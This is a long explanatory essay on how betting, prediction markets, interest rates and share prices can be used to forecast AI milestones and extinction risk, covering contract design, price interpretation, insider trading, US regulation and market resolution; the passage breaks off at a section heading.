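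*You can't really bet on doom* recommends betting on intermediate events instead, arguing that a pessimist who gets many other things right will be more convincing. For example, people could bet on how many deaths AI causes in a year, or on whether an AI escapes its developers' control and keeps itself running. This works only for pessimists who expect such events before a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a capable AI will stay hidden until it can win has no reason to predict a rising death toll. An optimist can also predict many accidents without expecting extinction.

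The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for winnings other than money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), he suggested paying someone with longer timelines now in return for a promise to admit publicly that he had been right, and give him a platform, if they later moved a long way towards his view. He also suggested paying them for a two-hour recorded discussion. Either deal could be worth the money because a pessimist can use influence before a catastrophe. But in the first deal, the person who has to make the admission also decides whether they have changed their mind.

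### Scoring forecasters against one another

Researchers have also looked for ways to score extinction forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn points for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to try to be accurate, the natural answer for all of them is the most accurate one they can find.

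Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Those scored on predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check accuracy only on questions that had answers. Forecasters have had little practice with extinction, and most of them could be wrong in the same direction.

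A forecaster who disagrees with the rest also has a reason to hide it. Say Ana gives extinction a 20% chance but expects the other teams' median to be 1%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects to lose 0.036 points by writing 20% and nothing by writing 1%. The scores would measure how well forecasters understand each other, a useful skill, but not whether the pessimists or the optimists were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores and argues that it would be worth using even if the gains in information were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.

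Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to a market. Traders report their forecasts in turn, and after each report there is some chance that the market closes. All but a few of them then receive a payment based on the final forecast. If that forecast is q, a trader who reported x scores

q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x)

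This is the average log score the trader would earn if the event had probability q, and it is highest when x equals q. With a final forecast of 10%, a trader who reported 10% scores −0.33 and one who reported 1% scores −0.47. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the last forecast as a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the earlier reports and has information of their own.

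Traders in such a market do best by reporting their true beliefs if they expect the last forecaster to reason as they would with the extra information. Optimists and pessimists often don't expect this of each other. A pessimist who expects the last forecaster to be a complacent optimist does best by reporting a low number.

The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* warns against a simpler design, in which an ordinary prediction market settles at its own final price, and calls such a market a bubble without fundamental value. In one case, researchers settled a market this way because the scientific replications that traders were betting on took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the replications. In an extinction market, traders would know from the start that they could never be paid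 for correctly predicting the end of the world.

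## How markets price AI milestones

Most of the money traded on AI goes into contracts that settle within weeks or months. Around the end of 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. The arrival of AGI attracts far less. By June 2026, traders had exchanged only about $78,000 on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a record of trading on Polymarket. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests this is because many of the big questions about AI take years to answer, depend on other events or are hard to resolve, while sports bets pay sooner.

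### What traders can buy

Kalshi lists contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by various dates. In April 2026, they traded at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for one before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. Solflare is a crypto wallet whose users can trade these contracts. In June, contracts on any company announcing AGI stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% for one before 2030 and 73% for one before 2031, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. These prices predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

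Subtracting each price from the next gives the implied chance for each period:

- OpenAI: 15% before 2027, 11% in 2027, 18% in 2028 or 2029, 56% later or never
- Any company: 64% before 2029, 7% in 2029, 2% in 2030, 27% later or never

The prices for "any company" imply an oddly low 7% chance (2/29) that somebody will announce AGI in 2030 if nobody has done so before then. Traders may think that companies will have lost interest in the word by then. More likely, too few people trade the longest contract to keep its price in line with the others.

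People trade much more on which company will have the best model on a given date. By 14 August 2026, they had traded more than $8.7 million on Kalshi's contract for the end of the year, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude stood at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%. The winner is whichever company leads LM Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

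LM Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one AI to the other. A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the votes, so millions of dollars can depend on a difference that most users would not notice. According to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, Polymarket settled its December 2025 contract on the scores at noon on the last day of the month and broke ties alphabetically, so Anthropic would have beaten Google in a tie.

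Other contracts depend on a benchmark, such as Kalshi's on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, whose questions are regularly rewritten, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model led OpenAI's best by two points. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A contract against Anthropic cost a little over 40 cents and, if the panel was right, was worth 65 cents.

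Kalshi's LiveBench market lists nine companies, and if an unlisted company leads the ranking, all nine contracts pay nothing. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place in August, and the panel gave unlisted companies a 9.5% chance of leading. By the panel's estimate, someone who bought all nine contracts for a total of 95 cents would lose 4.5 cents on average, even though the purchase might look like a guaranteed profit of 5 cents.

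### Pricing an announcement

The AGI contracts pay out based on a company's statement, regardless of what its AI can do. Kalshi's contract covering any company requires an explicit claim to have achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" isn't enough. Kalshi's OpenAI contract has a one-sentence rule and uses OpenAI as its only source. Polymarket accepts an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative and also relies on a consensus of credible reporting.

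A company can claim AGI early to impress investors, or build AGI without calling it that. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted Astra with "welcome to the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that Huang's post also promoted Nvidia's chips. Neither man explicitly said that his own company had achieved AGI. If Brockman had said so, his statement could have decided several of these contracts, even though the model would have been the same.

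Markets can therefore give an AGI announcement a much higher chance of happening soon than forecasts give AGI itself. When traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036, as The Information reported, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce it within the following year. Both forecasts could be right if companies announce AGI before most people would accept that they have it. Manifold's use of play money, different traders and different definitions could also explain some of the gap.

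Contracts on the best model have a similar problem. In mid-October 2026, about a month after Brockman's remark, Polymarket traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of having October's best model, compared with 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and 3.5% for Meta (吳, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, 2026). If these contracts use LM Arena again, traders were forecasting which model's answers its visitors would prefer, and a model that excels at long research tasks may not win that vote.

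### How many beliefs become one price

The same opinions can produce very different market prices, so a price may not match the traders' average opinion, though people often read it that way. In a market on an AGI announcement, half the traders might put the chance at 5% and half at 60%, all with the same budget. If they all stake everything, the price settles at 50 cents, even though their average estimate is 32.5%.

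At a price of π dollars, $1 buys 1/π contracts for the announcement or 1/(1 − π) contracts against it. Every contract for it needs a matching contract against it. If a share s of the money is on the announcement, the numbers match when

s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π), so π = s

The economist Charles Manski published this result in 2006. With half the money on each side, the price is 50 cents, and it would stay there even if the more confident group raised its estimate from 60% to 99%.

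In Manski's model, a price therefore gives only a range for the average belief. At a price π, a share π of the money belongs to people whose beliefs lie between π and 100%, and the rest belongs to people with beliefs between zero and π. The average belief, weighted by budget, must then be between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 15%, like Kalshi's for an OpenAI announcement before 2027, the average belief could be anywhere from 2% to 28%, and at 44%, anywhere from 19% to 69%.

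Few people stake everything they have, though. If traders instead follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, someone with wealth w and belief p will arrange their bets so that they have wp/π if the event happens. Trading only moves money between people, so these amounts must add up to the total wealth the traders started with:

Σ wp/π = Σ w, so π = Σ wp / Σ w

The price is now the average belief weighted by wealth, as the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed. For the two groups in the example, it is (5% + 60%)/2 = 32.5%. If each trader has $100, one who puts the probability at 60% stakes about $41, and one who puts it at 5% stakes about $85.

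The table shows what happens when one group is richer.

| Who has the money | Price if everyone stakes everything | Price under the Kelly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups have the same | 50% | 32.5% |
| The 5% group has four times as much | 20% | 16% |
| The 60% group has four times as much | 60% | 49% |

In the last row, staking everything would push the price to 80%, but the 60% group stops buying once the price reaches 60%.

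A price of 16 cents could come from traders who all believe the probability is 16%, or from a crowd divided between 5% and 60% in which the traders at 5% have most of the money. Heavy trading suggests that people disagree, since people with the same belief have little reason to trade, but it doesn't show how far apart their estimates are.

Prices can also change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the two equally rich groups follow the Kelly rule and no announcement comes. Traders who started with $100 now have $59 if they put the probability at 60%, and $141 if they put it at 5%. If they trade next year's contract with the same beliefs, its price will be about 21%. If the announcement had come instead, a new contract on which the groups again believed 60% and 5% would start at about 56%. The price of yearly AGI contracts could fall from one year to the next just because the doubters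 keep winning.

### Money locked up for years

A Yes contract on an impossible event can trade well above zero, because traders who bet against it don't get their money back until the deadline. If the deadline is four years away and savings earn 4% a year, a dollar paid at the deadline is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about 85.5 cents, today. Anyone who pays more than that for No earns less than they would from savings, even if they are certain to win. The price of Yes can stay as high as 14.5 cents if a few hopeful buyers are willing to pay that much.

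With one year to go, this effect can account for about 4 cents, and with ten years to go, 32 cents. It also keeps people with less extreme views out of the market. At 4% interest, someone who thinks a four-year contract has a 10% chance of paying should buy Yes below 8.5 cents and No only if Yes costs more than 23 cents. Anywhere in between, they do better by leaving their money in the bank. (This assumes that Yes pays at the deadline. An AGI announcement could come earlier, which makes Yes slightly more attractive.)

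Paying interest on open positions fixes most of this. Kalshi began paying interest in late 2024, at a variable rate that started around 4%. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward for holding positions in certain long-dated markets, mostly political ones. Buyers of No in Polymarket contracts without the reward still earn no interest on their money.

Manifold used loans instead. For a time, it gave users interest-free loans each day, equal to 2% of the money they had invested and not already borrowed back. After 35 days, a user had about half of their stake available for other bets, so betting on a market that closed in 2040 limited their other betting little more than betting on one that closed next month. But users had to repay the loan when they sold or the market settled, so they could lose money they had already bet elsewhere. Manifold later changed the terms.

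One of Kalshi's longest contracts is on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first. In April 2026, according to *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi's listings, traders were bidding 10 cents for Yes and asking 13. Buying No at 90 cents would earn about 11% in total, possibly over several decades. Interest on the position presumably makes this tolerable, but someone who could earn more in shares still has little reason to buy No and push the Yes price lower. The price is therefore weak evidence of whether Musk's chance is 10% or close to zero.

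### Contracts on extinction

Manifold's users have written markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given date. Nobody can collect on a correct Yes, so these prices are biased towards No. If every trader thought extinction 20% likely, a No contract that pays $1 would have an expected payout of 80 cents. But it would pay the full $1 in every future in which humanity survives, so traders who care only about those futures should keep buying No until Yes is almost free.

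A Yes buyer can still make money by selling early. Say Ana buys Yes at 3 cents because she expects frightening incidents in the next two years. If one happens and the price rises to 6 cents, she can sell and double her money before any catastrophe. Traders like Ana move the price in response to news, so changes in the price may be informative. The price level is much harder to interpret, because whoever holds the contract last gets nothing, so the price depends on what traders think other traders will pay.

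The long wait for a payout has the opposite effect, making Yes too expensive rather than too cheap. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, hardly anyone would pay more than 6 cents for a No contract that paid $1 in 2100. Mana earns no interest, but users can still put it into markets that settle sooner. There is no reason to think that the two biases cancel out, so a 5% price in such a market shouldn't be read as a 5% chance of extinction, or as proof that traders aren't worried.

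### Thin trading

A contract's price can be unreliable if few people trade it, even if its terms are well chosen. The table compares trading volumes across AI contracts. The figure for the 2025 AGI contract comes from Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, and the figure for the benchmark-score contract from Struct's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* (Chatbot Arena is an older name for LM Arena).

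| Contract | Venue | Total traded | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI at the end of 2026 | Kalshi | $8.7 million | August 2026 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | Polymarket | $1.82 million | June 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Polymarket | $358,000 | After the deadline |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | $78,000 | June 2026 |
| A model scores at least 1600 on LM Arena by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | $14,493 | June 2026 |

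These totals overstate how much money is at stake, because a contract adds to the volume each time it changes hands. The $78,000 on AGI before 2027 came from 504 traders, about $155 each, and Struct put the contract's liquidity at about $9,000. One person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price by several points. Anyone who thought the new price was far off would have had a reason to trade against it, but could have gained a few thousand dollars at most.

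Thin trading also makes the displayed probability less precise than it looks. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that Anthropic would go public at between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at that price is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Nobody was offering to trade at 65.5 cents, and a person whose own estimate was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade.

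The gap between buying and selling prices matters more for unlikely outcomes. Polymarket showed about 7% for a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but a Yes share cost 11.1 cents to buy and could be sold for only 3.2 cents. "Between 3% and 11%" would be a more accurate quote. This contract had attracted $319,365 across all its outcomes, four times as much as the AGI contract had by June.

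### Traders who already know

People inside an AI company usually know about a release before the public does. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The article also cites a WIRED report that the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets around events at OpenAI. In one case, 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its browser. Polymarket's trades are visible on a public blockchain, but the wallets don't carry names, so some of the bettors may have been outsiders acting on a leak.

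In June, US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading after he won more than $1 million on Polymarket. He allegedly used company data, apparently about searches rather than AI models (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*).

No one knows how common insider trading is in AI contracts. The most systematic count, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), covers other subjects. It examined 78,496 Polymarket bets on unlikely outcomes and classed 556 of the 12,355 wallets behind them as potential insiders. It also identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military action.

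Insiders make prices more accurate at the expense of everyone who trades with them. Suppose outsiders think a model has a 20% chance of coming out by Friday, and one buyer in ten knows that it will. A seller who can't tell the buyers apart should expect a contract that pays $1 on release to pay out 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20%, or 28% of the time, and ask at least 28 cents for it. Outsiders who put the chance at 20% or 25% then have no reason to buy. A sudden rise in the price of a release-date contract is therefore worth taking seriously as news, and is a bad time to bet against the release.

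Inside knowledge matters much less for distant milestones. An OpenAI researcher may know how an unreleased model performs, but nobody there knows whether the company will announce AGI in 2029. In the last few days before an announcement, though, a few executives and press officers would know almost everything relevant. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading its contract on an AGI announcement by any company. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude many of the people who know most about how fast AI is improving, so the price reflects their knowledge only if they break the rule or tell others what they know.

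### US rules on these contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange offer their contracts under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. An exchange can certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without waiting for approval. The CFTC can block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Contracts on benchmark scores or product launches don't obviously fall into any of these categories.

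The law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. In a November 2024 filing on changes to its limits on how many contracts a member may hold, Kalshi listed this requirement among the principles it had checked the changes against. Contracts on an AGI announcement are hard to reconcile with the requirement, because the people who decide whether to make the announcement also decide which bets win. These contracts involve too little money to give OpenAI a financial reason to time an announcement around them, but an employee who helps draft one might be tempted to buy a few thousand dollars' worth of contracts.

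CFTC rules prohibit trading on confidential information obtained by deception or used in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. They don't prohibit people from trading simply because they know more than others, so an independent researcher who tests a public model and concludes that it will top a benchmark can bet on that conclusion. Exchanges can set stricter rules, and ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes their efforts to curb insider trading under pressure from Congress.

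## What interest rates and share prices say about AI forecasts

Contracts on an AGI announcement attract little money, whereas private investors hold many trillions of dollars in US government bonds. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an essay, *AGI and the EMH*, that these bonds are a far larger bet on AI timelines. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have little reason to save. If enough investors expected either, fewer would lend, and borrowers would have to pay higher interest. But governments could still borrow cheaply for 30 years or more, so investors apparently didn't expect AI to transform the world any time soon.

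The argument is about real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Investors can read these from inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that beliefs about AI should affect even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as Treasury bonds.

### One formula, two explanations

Economists relate interest rates to growth with the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues count the risk of extinction as part of impatience, but the rule is easier to follow with that risk written separately:

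real interest rate = impatience + growth × aversion to uneven consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is the interest people would want for waiting a year if there were no growth and no danger, here 1%. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. The essay sets it to 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The rate is then:

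- Ordinary times, with 2% growth: 1% + 2% = 3%
- The same growth and a 3% risk of extinction each year: 1% + 2% + 3% = 6%
- No risk of extinction, but 5% growth: 1% + 5% = 6%

In the second case, humanity has about a 60% chance of dying out within 30 years. In the third, people are more than four times as rich by then. The interest rate is 6% in both, so an observer can't tell from a rise in rates whether people expect extinction or a boom.

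With 30% growth, the formula gives a real rate of 31%. But nobody knows when such growth might start, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The model assumes that if it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The table shows how much different timelines add to the 30-year real rate.

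| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The chance of extinction has little effect on the interest rate in this model. With a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

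At the end of 2022 the actual US rate was 1.6%, whereas the model gives 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and rely instead on how much its predicted rate differs between timelines. But the 1.2-point gap is larger than the increase the model predicts from a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors as a group didn't give transformative AI a 50% chance within five or ten years, but they can't show whether investors gave it a 2% or a 20% chance over two decades.

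### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. In August 2026 the US 30-year real rate was about 3%, close to its highest level in 18 years, according to Salkunrakentaja's *AI-buumi imee pääomaa velkamarkkinoilta* (2026). The 10-year rate was 2.38% around the start of September, according to El Cronista's *Nvidia deslumbra, pero el partido se juega en las tasas* (2026).

When Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, declared in September that AGI had arrived, Halperin disagreed. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had just spent three hours supervising an AI model while it moved his playlists to Spotify. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one percentage point to real interest rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk about growth of 10% or more,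 real rates should be near 10%.

Interest rates have risen since the end of 2022, which a believer in short timelines could cite as support, but much of the rise probably has other causes. The 30-year rate is up by about 1.4 points, slightly more than a 20% chance of transformative AI over two decades would add in the model. The 10-year rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.12% by September 2023, about two-thirds of its total rise to date, and Bloomberg's *AI Fantasy Fades as Wall Street Reels From Real-World Rate Jump* (2023) attributed that increase to the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation.

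Governments and AI companies have also been borrowing heavily. Estimates of big technology companies' bond borrowing in 2026 range from about $250 billion to $400 billion, depending on which companies they include. The US government deficit is about $1.9 trillion, or 5.8% of GDP, compared with an average of 3.8% over the past 50 years. The excess over that average is about $650 billion, so unusually high government borrowing may be a bigger cause than data centres.

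Even the part of the rise that comes from data centres doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth, because a company will borrow to build one if it expects customers to rent the computers at a profit. The essay's argument is about ordinary savers and lenders who see less point in saving, and they may not have changed their minds.

### Would traders correct a wrong rate?

The case for trusting bond prices is that a trader who spotted a mistake could make a fortune. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Chow and colleagues put the average duration of privately held US government bonds at about four years and their total value at about $17 trillion. If rates rose by three points, those bonds would lose about 12% of their value, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with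 over ten years to run, which gives their estimate of $1 trillion at stake. No single trader could collect anything close to $1 trillion, because selling so many bonds would push the price down long before the trader had finished, but even a tiny share would pay for a lot of research on AI.

They also found that higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. They ran no formal tests and warned that the periods overlap. None of these countries had growth close to 30%.

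The evidence on extinction is weaker. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. A few papers found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, although Chow and colleagues see severe limitations in this research. These studies fit the theory that people save less when they expect to die sooner. It fits less well with the observation that people don't spend much more freely after a fatal diagnosis. But a person who learns about their own illness has much clearer information than an investor reading arguments about AI.

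Critics doubt that bond traders have considered the question. Most are trying to predict inflation or the Federal Reserve's next decision, and their employers judge them on this year's results. A commenter under Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argued that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. The essay cites cases where traders were quick, such as when they apparently identified the company responsible for the Challenger space shuttle disaster before any official finding. But the cause of that disaster was already a fact that engineers could work out, unlike the year in which AI will transform the economy.

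Traders who do expect AI soon may also prefer to spend their money rather than bet it, and *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. To bet on rising rates, a trader has to sell bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Around the start of September 2026, a 30-year US bond yielded 5.23% and the Federal Reserve's overnight rate was about 3.6%. A short seller therefore had to pay about 1.6 percentage points a year more than they could earn on the cash from the sale. Waiting ten years for rates to rise would cost roughly 16% of the position, and a temporary fall in rates could force the trader to close it early.

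Chow and colleagues reply that the trade can pay off well before AI arrives, as long as other investors start expecting AI while money is still useful. To rule this out, someone has to believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that investors won't see it coming. Christiano, who expects a more gradual change than Yudkowsky does, has written that he was short 30-year government bonds. The essay also suggests borrowing money now, which doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind, though lenders limit how much pessimists can borrow.

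A trade like Christiano's could also have made money for reasons unrelated to AI. If the real rate on a bond with a duration of 20 years rose from 1.6% to 3%, the bond would lose roughly a quarter of its price. The short seller would profit, before costs, even if government deficits caused the whole rise.

Other objections concern the formula. One is that if only a few people get rich from AI, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues answer that prices roughly reflect an average weighted by wealth, so the few who get rich would matter most, and that 30% growth would have to benefit most of the economy anyway. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. This matters because new products could reduce people's aversion to uneven consumption. If the figure for that aversion were 0.5 instead of 1,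 a rise in growth from 2% to 5% would add only 1.5 points to the real rate, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of deficits. Even at 0.5, growth of 30% would push the real rate to 16%.

Pessimists who expect a terrible event that most people survive could even lower interest rates, because they would save for it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) studies a different motive to save. In its model, AI takes over people's jobs, and each household controls a share of the AI workforce that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Competition for wealth then raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If Maresca is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But the model also adds a third explanation for high rates, besides the expectation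 of a boom or of extinction.

### Why share prices are harder to read

A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at an interest rate. If a dividend of $1 next year grows by 3% a year forever and investors require an 8% return, the share is worth $1/(0.08 − 0.03) = $20. Suppose AI raises dividend growth to 5% but also raises interest rates, so investors require 11%. The share is then worth $1/(0.11 − 0.05), or about $17. Chow and colleagues therefore think that even safe, successful AI could lower share prices.

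High valuations of AI companies show that investors expect large profits from AI, but those profits could come from useful software that never becomes AGI. AGI could also arrive without large profits for its makers if competition forces them to cut prices. Halperin compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Uber and Lyft in this respect. High share prices are also not evidence that extinction is unlikely, because shares, like contracts against extinction, pay out only to survivors.

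Share prices also react to a lot of news that has no bearing on timelines, so they can move without anyone revising a forecast of AGI. On the first trading day after Huang's AGI announcement, Nvidia fell by 2% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. An analyst told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained, which suggests that investors were reconsidering which companies would win. On 12 November, Huang resigned amid a board investigation. Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) reported that Nvidia was trading at about 12 times its expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2012, and that investors also feared tighter regulation after the midterm elections. According to AFP's *Markets whiplashed as Huang quits Nvidia* (2026), technology shares sank on the day Huang resigned and then quickly rebounded.

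Selling shares short, which pessimists sometimes consider, is a poor way to bet on AI catastrophe. Suppose Ana sells $100 of shares short because she expects AI to kill everyone by 2030. If the shares double during an AI boom, she loses $100 whether AI then goes well or kills everyone. She makes money only if other investors panic early enough for her to spend it. Selling bonds short suits her better, since a boom and a growing fear of extinction should both raise interest rates and so lower bond prices, although frightened investors may buy government bonds for safety.

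### Betting that the bubble bursts

Prediction markets also offer contracts on a crash in AI shares. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* pays out if at least three of these six things happen by the deadline:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- A fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
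- The rental price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, falls to $1 or less for five days in a row.
- One of five hardware suppliers, including TSMC and Broadcom, closes 50% below its all-time high.

Two of these events could happen during a boom, since someone might buy OpenAI at a record price and better chips could make the H100 cheap to rent. The rules also require the events to occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which leaves it unclear whether the 90 days run before the deadline, after it or between the first event and the third.

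Traders had exchanged $2.9 million on these contracts by August 2026, but large trades would have been difficult. In June, Accrue's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* showed only about $14,000 of liquidity, with buyers bidding 20.3 cents and sellers asking 24.7. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported that the implied probability of a burst by the end of the year fell to 12% in August and 6% on 10 October.

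Share prices had peaked only days earlier, according to the column *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026). By 1 December the main semiconductor index was 45% below its peak and Nvidia was nearly 40% below. The semiconductor condition had probably been met, but Nvidia had not yet fallen far enough to meet its own. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question proposed to forecasters, used a looser definition of a burst, a fall of 30% or more in shares such as Nvidia, so people who agreed on every share price could still disagree about whether the bubble had burst.

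Warnings of a crash have a poor record. The column cites a study of 170 years of articles in *The Economist*. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but such collapses happened about 5.7% of the time.

None of these contracts can settle a dispute about timelines, because investors could lose most of their money on data centres in 2026 and AGI could still arrive in 2032. But a crash might delay AI by making data centres harder to finance, so someone who has bet on fast progress in AI capabilities could buy such a contract as insurance. At 6 cents each, $60 would have bought contracts that paid $1,000 if the bubble burst before the deadline.

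## Settling the bet and handling disputes

When a deadline passes or a milestone seems to have been reached, someone has to decide who won. Prediction markets already hold the money, so traders argue only about what happened and what the terms meant. In a private bet, the winner also has to get the loser to pay.

### Who decides

Two people with a private bet normally settle it themselves and call in a judge only if they disagree. On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides the answer. The creator of *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was new to the site and had to ask other users whether he could settle one answer and leave the rest open. Manifold manages some questions itself, including the one about Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet.

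Metaculus staff settle the site's questions, and for questions about when something will happen, they also have to choose the date. For example, qumeric (2022), in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, asked when an AI would win gold in the informatics olympiad, a programming contest for high-school students. The 41 forecasters' combined estimate was 28 November 2025, but the question resolved to 3 February 2025. The olympiad takes place in summer, so the deciding result presumably came from a model that had worked on an earlier contest's problems.

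Kalshi determines the outcome of its own contracts, using the sources named in each contract's rules. Polymarket's international exchange uses an outside system called UMA instead. In November 2026, Polymarket described the process as follows:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands.
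3. After a dispute, a second round begins with a new proposal, which people can also dispute.
4. If someone does, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to submit evidence in UMA's chat channels.
5. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token then vote, which takes about 48 hours.

An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal. A disputed one takes four to six days.

A correct proposal usually earns $5, according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. To expect a profit, someone with no other stake in the market therefore has to be more than 99.3% sure (750/755) that the proposal will survive. The guide adds that nobody can challenge a proposal once it has been accepted, so a wrong answer can become final if nobody objects within two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes the same point in explaining how a baseball market was settled wrongly. Fewer people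 probably watch a contract on an obscure AI benchmark than a baseball game.

The token holders can vote No, Yes, "unknown" or "too early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. "Unknown" splits the money evenly, so anyone who paid less than 50 cents for a contract profits. If an event has a 10% chance of a Yes ruling and a 5% chance of an even split, a Yes contract is worth 12.5 cents rather than 10.

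Polymarket can also publish extra context after trading has begun. This context isn't allowed to change the fundamental intent of a question, but traders who disagree about the wording will often disagree about the intent too.

### Five pictures and three years

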